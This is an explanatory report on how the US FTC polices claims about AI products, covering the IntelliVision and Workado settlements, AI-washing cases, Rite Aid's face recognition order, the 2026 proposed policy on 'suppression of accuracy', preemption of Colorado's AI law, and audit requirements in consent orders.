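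The FTC generally ignores puffery, the boasts that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. "The hiring tool of your dreams" is probably puffery, but "98% accurate" certainly isn't. "Accurate" on its own is harder to classify, but next to a chart of test results it would look like a statement of fact.

The FTC rarely has much trouble meeting the third condition in AI cases. It presumes that express claims and claims about a product's central characteristics are material, reasoning that companies don't pay to advertise things buyers don't care about.

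### Why a true claim can still be unlawful

A seller must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. Lawyers call the evidence for a claim *substantiation*. The rule goes back to the FTC's 1972 decision in a case against the drug company Pfizer. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article, the FTC warned in that decision that a claim without a reasonable basis would violate Section 5 whether or not it was true.

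The FTC explained in its 1984 policy statement on substantiation that someone who makes an objective claim also implies that they have good grounds for it. Buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had no grounds. A seller without evidence has therefore misled buyers about the evidence, even if the product works.

Suppose the developer announces in January that "80% of the people our tool recommends turn out to be good employees", without having tested this. The FTC could already bring a case, even though nobody knows whether the claim is true. In June an auditor tests the claim and gets a result whose whole margin of error lies above 80%. The developer still broke the law in January. But the FTC says it is often inappropriate to sue over a claim that later evidence has proved true, and that such evidence can also persuade it to seek a narrower order. If the auditor had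 found 60% instead, the FTC could also have alleged that the claim was false, regardless of when the evidence was gathered.

The amount of evidence a seller needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. The FTC would probably expect more evidence for a claim about a hiring tool than for one about a photo filter, because a false claim about a hiring tool can deprive people of jobs. A seller that advertises a particular kind of evidence must have it, so "independent tests prove our tool is fair" requires independent tests.

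The substantiation rule also saves the FTC a lot of testing. Its lawyers would need applicants' records and a statistician to prove that the hiring tool is biased. They can instead ask the developer for its test results and, if it has none, show that it had no basis for claiming the tool was unbiased.

### IntelliVision and "zero bias"

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sells face recognition software to manufacturers. Its parent company built the software into a home security system and a smart-home touch panel that let people in by scanning their faces. From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and training on "millions of faces" on its website. It also said the system "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". In presentations to trade customers, the company claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

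The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, treats these claims in different ways, and alleges outright that those about accuracy and training were false. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST's public tests, and as of December 2023 none ranked in the top 100 at recognising that two photographs showed the same person. The company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, then used technology to create variants of those images. Variants can help a model handle different angles and lighting, but they don't increase the number of people in the training data.

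The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's claims about bias and about fooling the system were false or misleading, or that the company lacked substantiation when it made them. This wording lets the agency win on either ground. NIST's results showed that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and the FTC said the company had no testing to support its claim of "zero" bias. The company had done some testing of its defences against photographs and videos, but not enough to support an unqualified promise. Hardly any amount of testing could support one, because tests can't rule out every rare failure.

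Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, discussed the meaning of "bias" in such claims in a statement printed with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2024). He voted for the complaint but declined to say that an unbiased system must have equal error rates for every group, since people disagree about that on philosophical and political grounds. Because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, however, he concluded that the company had to substantiate every reasonable meaning, including equal error rates.

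Chouldechova showed that equal error rates usually conflict with predictive parity. If both are reasonable meanings of "free of bias", the hiring tool's developer will rarely have test results that support the unqualified slogan. The developer could have evidence for a cla‌im about what it measured, such as "In 2026, women's impact ratio was 0.93 among 12,000 applicants to six retailers".

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC quoted Samuel Levine, then its head of consumer protection, as saying that companies shouldn't advertise bias-free AI "unless they can back those claims up". After a 5–0 vote, the order became final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025).

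The FTC's order lasts 20 years. It bars IntelliVision from making claims about the accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias of its face recognition software unless it has "competent and reliable testing" at the time. The testing must meet all of these conditions:

- It draws on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area.
- Qualified people conduct and evaluate it objectively.
- Experts in the profession generally accept that it yields accurate and reliable results.

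IntelliVision must also record the dates, methods and results of its tests, how many images it used and how many different people they showed, any changes made to the images, and whatever demographic information it collected. It must keep even the results that contradict its claims. Counting people separately from images would expose the kind of inflation that the FTC alleged in the training claim.

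The order doesn't specify a minimum sample, a measure of bias or a largest permitted gap. IntelliVision may rely on outside testers but doesn't have to. Leaving the details to experts works fairly well for face recognition, where NIST has published test methods and results for years. For hiring tools, experts still disagree about basic questions such as which fairness measure to use, so the phrase "generally accepted" gives a developer much less guidance.

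### Workado and "98% accurate"

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, offered a limited free version of its AI-text detector and, from September 2023 to August 2024, also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. On its website, Workado claimed that the detector was 98% accurate, or in places 98.3%, and that the company had trained it on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

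According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not trained its AI-text detector at all. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, and its advertisements also promised to detect text from AI models other than ChatGPT.

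Workado ran no tests of its own. It took the 98.3% from the students' published results for academic text. The same results included figures for other kinds of writing, which it didn't advertise:

| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on non-academic text, human and AI mixed | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text detected | 53.2% |

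The FTC's press release blurred the distinction between the last two rows. It gave 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content and quoted an official saying that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, and does not measure how it did on human-written ones. If the mixed test was half human and half AI, and the figures in both rows came from the same run, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human texts, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

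The coin toss is a fair comparison, though, for marketers who used AI to write their copy, an important group of customers. They could run the copy through the detector to see whether it would pass as human, so only the 53.2% mattered to them. The error makes no difference to the legal case, because 74.5% is still far below 98%.

Workado settled, again without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC issued the final order on 21 August 2025. The company can't make claims about how well its detectors work without evidence that is "sufficient in quality, quantity, and timeliness". It must also email subscribers about the settlement.

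The FTC's order against Workado is more specific than its order against IntelliVision about which records the company must keep. Workado must keep records of the test data and its source, the mix of human and AI examples, and any steps taken to avoid overlap between training and test data. It must also keep documents explaining why the test data suits customers' expected use of the product. If Workado had considered that question in 2023, it would have had trouble justifying its use of a result for research summaries to support a claim about marketing copy. Developers in any field could use the list as a guide to what the FTC's lawyers will ask for.

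Customers won't necessarily see this evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) stated that Workado would have to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Neither the order proposed that April, the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), nor the final order contains this requirement. The order refers to a provision on a "Public Statement", but that provision is missing. When the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Workado disclose its detector's effectiveness online, the agency replied that the existing terms were adequate. Publishing the evidence would have cost Workado very little and let buyers check whether the test texts resembled their own.

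### From robot lawyers to listening phones

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted thirteen cases about "AI-washing", or misleading claims about AI products, from 2024 to May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. The FTC treats businesses as consumers when they buy products, so the developer of the hiring tool couldn't defend its slogan by saying it sells only to employers.

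Some cases, like Workado's, concern how well a product works. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's output was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. accessiBe paid $1 million over claims that its software could make any website meet accessibility guidelines for people with disabilities.

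Evolv Technologies makes weapons scanners used in schools. Its November 2024 settlement with the FTC bars unsupported claims about how well the scanners detect weapons, how often they give false alarms and how much labour they save, according to Everything-PR. Some schools also got 60 days to cancel their contracts.

In other cases, the FTC objected to claims about what AI would do for the buyer's income or workload. Growth Cave said its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course business. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026), the FTC alleged that users had to upload their own advertisements, set their own appointments and type in the messages to customers. The FTC also alleged that Air AI, which sold its services to entrepreneurs and small businesses, made false claims about likely earnings and refunds and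 misrepresented how its products performed.

Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold a service called "Active Listening". They claimed that it used AI to pick up conversations through people's smart devices and target advertisements, and that those people had agreed to it. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to conversations at all, and the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The FTC (2026) finalized its orders against the companies on 27 August, with payments totalling $930,000. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Cox's share was $880,000.

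The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with supplying the misleading marketing material that Cox used on its own customers. It could bring the same charge against the developer of the hiring tool if the developer gave a reseller a brochure containing false accuracy figures, even though the reseller would be the one making the claims.

### What the FTC can't easily do

The FTC has trouble getting money from companies that break only Section 5. For decades it asked federal courts to order refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) allows injunctions but not refunds.

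The FTC can still seek money by a slower route. According to DLA Piper, in the Cox case it would have needed a final order from its own administrative process, and then a second case in federal court. In that second case, the FTC must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Selling an email list as a listening device would probably meet that standard, but a developer's misreading of its own bias test might not. Cox paid without this full process because it settled.

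The FTC can seek money more directly when a company also breaks certain other laws or rules. For example, Inside Privacy reports that the FTC accused the cash-advance app Cleo AI of violating a law on online subscriptions as well as Section 5. The disputed claims were about the app's cash advances, not its AI. In October 2026 the agency was sending Cleo AI's customers more than $15.8 million, according to *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026). A company that exaggerates the accuracy of its business software often breaks no such additional law.

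Defendants may also pay far less than the judgment against them. The Air AI settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but AI Law Wiki reports that Air AI's operators have to pay only $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total, because they can't afford the rest.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Civil penalties mostly come later, if the company violates its order, and in 2025 they could reach $53,088 per violation. Workado's order required no payment. If a similar company had 1,000 subscribers at $49 a month, it would take in $588,000 a year, and an order like Workado's would let it keep the money. An unscrupulous seller might accept the legal bills and embarrassment for that much revenue.

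The agency also works case by case, and often slowly. IntelliVision's claims were on its website for about five years. An order binds the company that signed it, and competitors can only infer how the FTC might judge their own claims. Most of these cases settle and so set no court precedent. No judge has decided whether Ferguson was right that IntelliVision had to substantiate every reasonable meaning of "bias", and a company with enough money could challenge that reading.

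Finally, the FTC has few people who can test an AI system. In recent years it has had roughly 1,000 to 1,400 staff for all its consumer protection and competition work, and most of them aren't engineers. In both cases that depended on measured accuracy, it used numbers that NIST (for IntelliVision) and the Norwegian students (for Workado) had already published. Hiring tools have no public test comparable to NIST's, so in a case about a hiring tool the FTC would have to rely on the developer's own records, hire an expert, or argue that the developer had no evidence.

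### Small sellers and large developers

Many of the companies in these cases were small, and some sold little more than get-rich-quick schemes. None of the cases described here challenged a leading AI developer's claims about its own models, although far more people use those models than used Workado's detector. Critics can reasonably ask whether the FTC is pursuing the easiest targets.

The FTC's defence is that false claims also hurt honest companies. Chris Mufarrige, who directs its consumer protection work, said in the Workado announcement that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate sellers to reach consumers. If one company truthfully advertises a detector as 80% accurate and another falsely advertises 98%, buyers who can't test the detectors will choose the second. The honest company then loses sales or starts exaggerating as well. Small sellers can do this damage too, which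 is a good reason to pursue them but not a reason to leave large developers alone.

In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The news came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over harms to consumers.

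Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that the FTC is investigating the two companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts. It also cites a CBS report that the FTC planned to request information from METR, so an outside evaluator's files could become evidence about the companies it has examined. The FTC hasn't said publicly which claims or conduct it is looking at, and an investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing. If it leads to a case, both companies could afford to fight it, and a court might finally have to decide how much testing a claim about AI needs.

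## How has the FTC's position on algorithmic bias changed?

If a hiring tool's developer deletes "accurate and free of bias" from its website and makes no other claim about fairness, the FTC would find it much harder to bring a deception case, even if the tool marks women down for no good reason. But Section 5 of the FTC Act also bans unfair practices, which can be illegal even if the company claims nothing. In 2021, FTC staff warned that biased algorithms could violate this ban. In 2026, the agency proposed treating some undisclosed efforts to reduce bias as deceptive.

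### The 2021 staff post

In April 2021 the FTC published a post by Elisa Jillson, one of its lawyers, called "Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI". According to *FTC Warns of Greater Scrutiny Over Biased AI*, a summary from the time by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the main warning was that the agency could use Section 5 against companies that sell or use racially biased algorithms. The post also cited two narrower laws. The Fair Credit Reporting Act can apply when an algorithm helps to deny someone a job, housing, credit or insurance, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending.

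Companies were advised to look for groups missing from their training data, test an algorithm before using it and periodically afterwards, and consider publishing the results of independent audits or opening their data or source code to outsiders. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, had also asked staff to investigate discriminatory algorithms. She cited a program that was meant to direct medical help to the sickest patients but favoured healthier white patients over sicker patients of colour.

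A staff post isn't binding, and an agency's next leaders can ignore it, but campaigners still find this one useful. In July 2026, *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) cited it to show that the FTC can act against discrimination under Section 5.

### Unfairness and the Rite Aid case

The unfairness test has three conditions: a substantial injury, no reasonable way for consumers to avoid it, and no benefits that outweigh it. With the hiring tool, the injury would be lost interviews and wages. Applicants could hardly avoid it, since they rarely know that a program scored them. The tool saves recruiters time, but that would be a weak defence if the developer could remove most of the disparity, and still save that time, by dropping one question from the application form.

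Section 5 may protect the applicants even though they aren't the developer's customers. The ACLU (2026) notes that the FTC has consistently treated workers as consumers under Section 5. A bigger constraint is that the FTC can't call a practice unfair mainly because it violates public policy, such as the policy against discrimination, so it has to prove the injury.

In December 2023 the FTC applied the test to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, cameras in hundreds of its shops compared customers' faces with a database of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. When the software reported a match, employees might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police. The FTC alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches, and that employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. It also alleged that false matches were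 more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

The FTC could fairly easily argue that the case met all three conditions. Innocent people had been humiliated or kept from buying medicine. They couldn't avoid the cameras, because Rite Aid didn't tell them about the face recognition. And catching some shoplifters didn't justify running the software without basic precautions. According to the FTC, the company hadn't tested the software's accuracy before using it, had filled the database with poor-quality photographs and hadn't tracked false matches. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security.

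The FTC's case rested on what Rite Aid had failed to do, so the agency never had to say how equal the error rates should have been. This makes the case a more useful precedent against a developer that never tests for bias than against one that tests carefully, finds a gap and accepts it. Because Rite Aid settled, no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

### Ferguson and the turn of 2025

Andrew Ferguson joined the FTC in 2024 and became its chairman in January 2025. In the IntelliVision case, he had declined to define bias as unequal error rates, but had held the company to every reasonable meaning of "bias", which it had left undefined. Under this approach, the FTC doesn't need its own theory of fairness, since it only compares a seller's claims with the seller's evidence. In the DoNotPay case, Ferguson took a similarly narrow view of the agency's role. As Jindia and colleagues note, he wrote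 that "Congress has not given us power to regulate AI standing alone."

Ferguson also dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department. The complaint isn't public, but he said its use of Section 5 conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), Kevin Moriarty, who advised the previous FTC chair, finds this position hard to reconcile with what came later.

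In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called on the FTC to reconsider existing orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). An executive order the same month barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

The first order the FTC set aside, in December 2025, was against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. In 2024 the FTC had alleged that one of the assistant's features could produce customer reviews with details unrelated to what the user had typed, and so could help people post fake reviews. Ferguson and another Republican commissioner voted against the case. One objection printed with the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) was that a company's right to fight in court is little comfort, because an investigation is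 costly for most small businesses and many large ones. Rytr agreed to have the order set aside, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*.

The Rytr case and Colorado's AI law both raise the question of whether a toolmaker should be held responsible for what its customers do with the tool, although the Rytr case did not involve bias.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, aimed at state AI laws. In July the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", and singled out Colorado's law. The FTC had issued no statement when the deadline passed in March 2026. Moriarty reports that some observers assumed the idea had been abandoned.

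### The proposed policy statement of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments on it; the commission no longer had any Democratic members.

The FTC's argument begins with what AI companies promise. In its view, they have represented "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim to do faithfully and accurately what users ask (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). They make explicit promises in advertising, as when xAI marketed its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking". They make the implicit promise simply by selling AI as a tool for solving problems. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, quotes the FTC's view that truth and accuracy are "in many cases implicit objectives" of what users ask for. The law firm Spencer Fane adds that the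 FTC cites data suggesting that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

The FTC thinks a developer has probably misled users if it deliberately steers its system towards a goal they didn't request and wouldn't expect, and doesn't tell them. It considers the deception material because users may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised, or rely on answers that are worse by design. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Other possible motives include public pressure, the developer's own politics and a wish to comply with state law.

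A developer can avoid liability by disclosing what it has done. The disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service won't do. The further the system departs from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

The FTC treats unintended errors differently. A "hallucination", a false statement that a model produces because of the limits of the technology, doesn't by itself break the law, but a company could still break it by deceiving people about how often its model hallucinates. The FTC also accepts that AI systems balance many goals, such as brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes want fiction.

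The hiring tool might have misread a date and rejected a good applicant, which is an error, or the developer might have secretly retrained it to favour applicants from poor neighbourhoods, which is steering. An outsider who sees only the scores may not be able to tell which happened, so the FTC would need the developer's records.

The 2026 proposal goes well beyond the cases against IntelliVision and Workado, in which the companies had made specific claims. Moriarty points to *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel. FTC staff had argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The commission rejected this argument because it would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits", and treated the silence as unfair instead. The 2026 proposal relies on a similarly broad implied promise.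 If the theory holds, a future FTC could use it against a chatbot that recommends products from paying partners, since users might reasonably expect impartial advice.

### What Colorado's law requires

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The FTC read the law as requiring AI companies to avoid outputs that might lead to a disparate impact, even through a customer's foreseeable use of them.

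Colorado had already repealed the law at the centre of the dispute by the time the FTC acted, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). Its replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care, so it would cover the hiring tool if the retail chain used it in Colorado. The developer would have to give the chain specified documentation, and the chain would have to notify applicants. If an applicant sued for discrimination under existing state law, the new law would govern how the court divided the blame between the developer and the chain.

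The FTC objects to this last part. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency is concerned that AI companies may suppress accuracy to get more equal results, because they can be liable for discriminatory outcomes caused by their customers' use of a product. But in joint comments, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) note that a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the chain used the hiring tool to decide whom to dismiss, against the developer's instructions, the developer would probably not be liable.

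### Arguments for and against the proposal

The best argument for the proposal is that someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a mortgage has no practical way to find out that its developer has steered its answers toward another goal. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, describes the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people increasingly depend on them for information. Sayyed (2026) supports the narrower point that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. Some companies may also welcome a federal argument against the growing number of differing state rules.

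Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF oppose the FTC's proposed policy, but they cite a real case of the kind of harm it claims to address. After one update, xAI's Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The groups say the FTC has taken no action against xAI over such incidents, and they suspect the agency would enforce the policy according to a company's perceived politics.

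Their main objection is constitutional. Developers choose what a model reads in training, which answers to reward and how it should behave, and the groups compare these choices to a newspaper's editorial decisions. If the FTC told newspapers to drop their "ideological objectives" or print a disclaimer, few people would call that consumer protection. Jindia and colleagues also see viewpoint discrimination, because the FTC's examples of distortion all come from one side of politics. The free-market Cato Institute (2026) objects too. It accuses the FTC of making itself an "arbiter of truth", and compares this to the agency's warning to Apple in February 2026 that the company's choice of news stories might deceive users.

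The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating misleading sales claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Moriarty's reading supports this reply because it applies the legal analysis to companies' claims about their models rather than to the models' output. Under that reading, a company could sell a "woke" chatbot if it was open about it. The reply is fair for explicit claims but weaker when the FTC infers the claim from the nature of the product and then judges which answers depart from it.

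The joint comments also apply the FTC's substantiation rule to the agency itself. They say it demands evidence from advertisers but cites no survey or complaint data showing that consumers expect what it says they expect. The 90% figure doesn't show this either, because it describes how people behave, not what they believe about a developer's aims. The ACLU argues that people expect AI tools to obey the law, including discrimination law, but its evidence is also thin. It cites a survey of UK adults, not the American consumers the FTC is concerned with. In that survey, 91% said that AI should be developed and used in ways that treat people fairly, which is what they want and may differ from what they expect.

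The ACLU's other argument matters more for bias audits. The ACLU argues that rejecting a job applicant is conduct, which the law can regulate even when software carries it out. On this view, a ban on discriminatory hiring doesn't require a model to produce false output. The distinction works well for the hiring tool, whose score leads directly to a rejection, but is harder to apply to a chatbot that a recruiter asks for an opinion.

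### Does reducing bias make a system less accurate?

The FTC's theory assumes that reducing a disparity is likely to make a model less accurate. This is sometimes true. If a model already makes the best possible predictions and the groups really differ, any change that brings their selection rates together will make the predictions worse.

Often, though, the disparity is a sign of error. Jindia and colleagues describe an algorithm that allocated medical funding and treated Black patients' lower early spending as evidence that they needed less care, when they may simply have had less money. Correcting that mistake would make the system fairer and more accurate. NCLC, a consumer law centre that represents people on low incomes, accuses the FTC in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* of wrongly claiming that any attempt to remove bias makes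 a system less accurate.

The data used to measure accuracy may also be biased. Suppose 50 of 100 women would do a job well, but prejudiced managers rate only 40 of those 50, and none of the other 50, as satisfactory. A model that reproduces the managers' ratings scores 100% when tested against them. A model that identifies all 50 good workers scores 90%, because it disagrees with the managers about 10 women. A developer that replaced the first model with the second would appear to have suppressed accuracy.

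Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that "accuracy" is clear enough for a program that diagnoses disease, which can be checked against known cases, but less clear for one that evaluates job applications, and incoherent for a language model as a whole. The FTC concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". In 2024 Ferguson dealt with that difficulty by holding IntelliVision to the word "bias" because the company had chosen to use it. Under the proposal, a developer could face the same difficulty without having used the word.

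### Can a policy statement override a state law?

A federal law can override, or *preempt*, a state law in three main ways. Congress can say so expressly, which the FTC concedes it didn't do in the FTC Act. A federal law also preempts a state law if nobody could obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

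That is true, but Colorado's law doesn't require anyone to deceive customers. Moriarty points out that a company can satisfy both laws by adjusting its model and disclosing the change. The FTC's exception for disclosure therefore undermines any claim that obeying both is impossible.

The remaining argument is obstacle preemption, for which the FTC cites *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*. In that 1988 case, the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law requiring interstate gas pipelines to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. But Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities, and it hasn't given the FTC such control over AI design. Ferguson is an awkward advocate for this argument because he called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

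In a better version of this argument, suggested by Arnold & Porter, the FTC could say that state liability pushes developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. This might persuade a court if a state law led to thousands of small adjustments in a general chatbot. It is less convincing for Colorado's revised law, which covers only systems intended for important decisions and requires developers to document them.

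An FTC policy statement wouldn't preempt state law by itself, even if its argument were good. The Supreme Court has held that policy statements lack the force of law, and that courts needn't accept an agency's mere assertion that a state law is an obstacle to federal objectives. The joint comments cite the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which issued a policy statement on internet freedoms in 2005 and tried to enforce it against the cable company Comcast three years later. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010 because a policy statement can't give an agency powers that Congress hasn't granted.

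If the FTC adopts its proposal, Colorado's law will therefore remain in force. The FTC could sue a company under Section 5 and argue before a judge that complying with Colorado's law is no excuse, or a company sued in Colorado could ask a judge to rule that federal law protects it.

A statement with no legal force can still change behaviour. Companies may drop bias corrections to avoid an expensive investigation, a concern similar to the objection printed with the Rytr order. States may also hesitate to pass or enforce laws, as TechFreedom warned in a March 2026 letter. The letter quotes Ferguson's own view that agencies go too far when they announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement".

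### Adjusting a model after a bias audit

If an audit found that the hiring tool had an impact ratio of 0.75 for women, the developer's risk under the proposal would depend on how the developer responded.

It might discover that the model marks applicants down for career breaks, and that these breaks don't predict job performance. Removing the penalty would help the chain find good employees, which is why it bought the tool. The FTC would have little reason to call this steering, but a cautious developer would keep the test results.

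A harder case is when the developer has to choose between two versions of the model. One correctly predicts first-year ratings for 81% of new employees and has an impact ratio of 0.75. The other is right for 80% and has a ratio of 0.90. Many employers would choose the second, if only to reduce the risk of a discrimination suit. But if the developer chose it for them and continued to advertise "the most accurate predictions possible", the FTC could say that the developer had pursued an undisclosed goal. The developer could protect itself by giving customers both pairs of figures and explaining its choice. That would be good practice under any administration, because the employer has to defend its hiring decisions.

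The developer might instead add five points to every woman's score. Disclosure wouldn't make this legal, because federal employment law forbids adjusting test scores by sex or race.

Arnold & Porter note that it isn't clear whether a general disclosure would be enough, such as a statement that outputs are designed to comply with discrimination law. It is also unclear who must be told. The FTC suggests that disclosures may have to reach people on whom a company uses the system, such as employees, but the hiring tool's developer has no direct contact with applicants. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not know how the original developer steered it.

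Federal law also creates pressure to reduce disparities, as Colorado's does. The ACLU cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court let disparate impact claims proceed against a company that supplies applicant-screening software. The plaintiff had been rejected for more than a hundred jobs. Because those claims arise under federal law, the developer would have a reason to correct its tool even if every state repealed its AI law, and the FTC can't preempt an act of Congress.

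### Where things stand

A month after public comments closed on 31 July 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, with no effective date. The commissioners could adopt it, rewrite it or leave it as a draft, but companies can already see from it how the current leadership reads Section 5.

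The FTC still brings some cases over algorithms that harm people. In July 2026 it announced a settlement with RentGrow, whose tenant-screening tool had allegedly produced inaccurate reports. That case relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, one of the laws mentioned in the 2021 post, and concerned errors in individuals' reports rather than differences between groups.

In July 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into personalised pricing, in which sellers use data about people to set each person's price. The practice could lead the agency to consider group differences again, because a pricing algorithm might charge more in mainly Black neighbourhoods without the seller making a false claim. To challenge that under Section 5, the FTC would probably have to return to the unfairness test it used against Rite Aid.

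## Does the FTC require audits, and does an audit protect a company?

No general FTC rule requires companies to audit their AI systems. The 2021 staff post recommended independent audits, but companies could ignore it. If a company settles with the FTC, however, a consent order can require it to test its products, keep records or hire an outside *assessor*, an independent professional who checks its compliance.

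### What the AI orders require

Neither IntelliVision nor Workado has to hire an assessor. Each must have evidence for its claims and keep records that the FTC can ask to see. According to the FTC, Workado must also file compliance reports, which the company writes itself.

Rite Aid's order has far more detailed testing rules. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, if the company uses another kind of biometric surveillance, or goes back to face recognition after its five-year ban, it must test the system beforehand and at least once a year. The tests must:

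- reproduce the conditions in which the company uses the system, including what its employees do
- use only people who have agreed to take part
- check the system's results against other evidence, such as an identity document
- measure whether error rates differ significantly by race, sex, age or disability, alone or in combination.

Rite Aid must stop using a system if it has reason to believe that the system's errors could lead to discrimination or other serious harm and it can't quickly remove the risk.

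An auditor of the hiring tool could borrow most of these rules, but the order lets Rite Aid run the tests itself. It requires outside assessments only of the company's information security, every two years for 20 years, so no outsider has to check whether the software mistakes customers for thieves.

| Order | What the company must test or prove | What an outside assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | Claims about accuracy and bias | No assessor |
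| Workado | Claims about how well its detectors work | No assessor |
| Rite Aid | Accuracy and group differences of biometric surveillance | Information security |
| Facebook, 2012 and 2020 | Its privacy safeguards | The privacy programme |

### How the outside assessments work

The FTC has long used assessors in its privacy and data security orders. The best-known example is its 2012 order against Facebook, over claims about users' privacy. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011), Facebook had to get an assessment from a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional" within 180 days and then every other year for 20 years. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PwC.

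Jim Kohm, of the FTC's enforcement division, said in 2011 that the agency didn't want an auditor who would rubber-stamp a company's procedures. He predicted that an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

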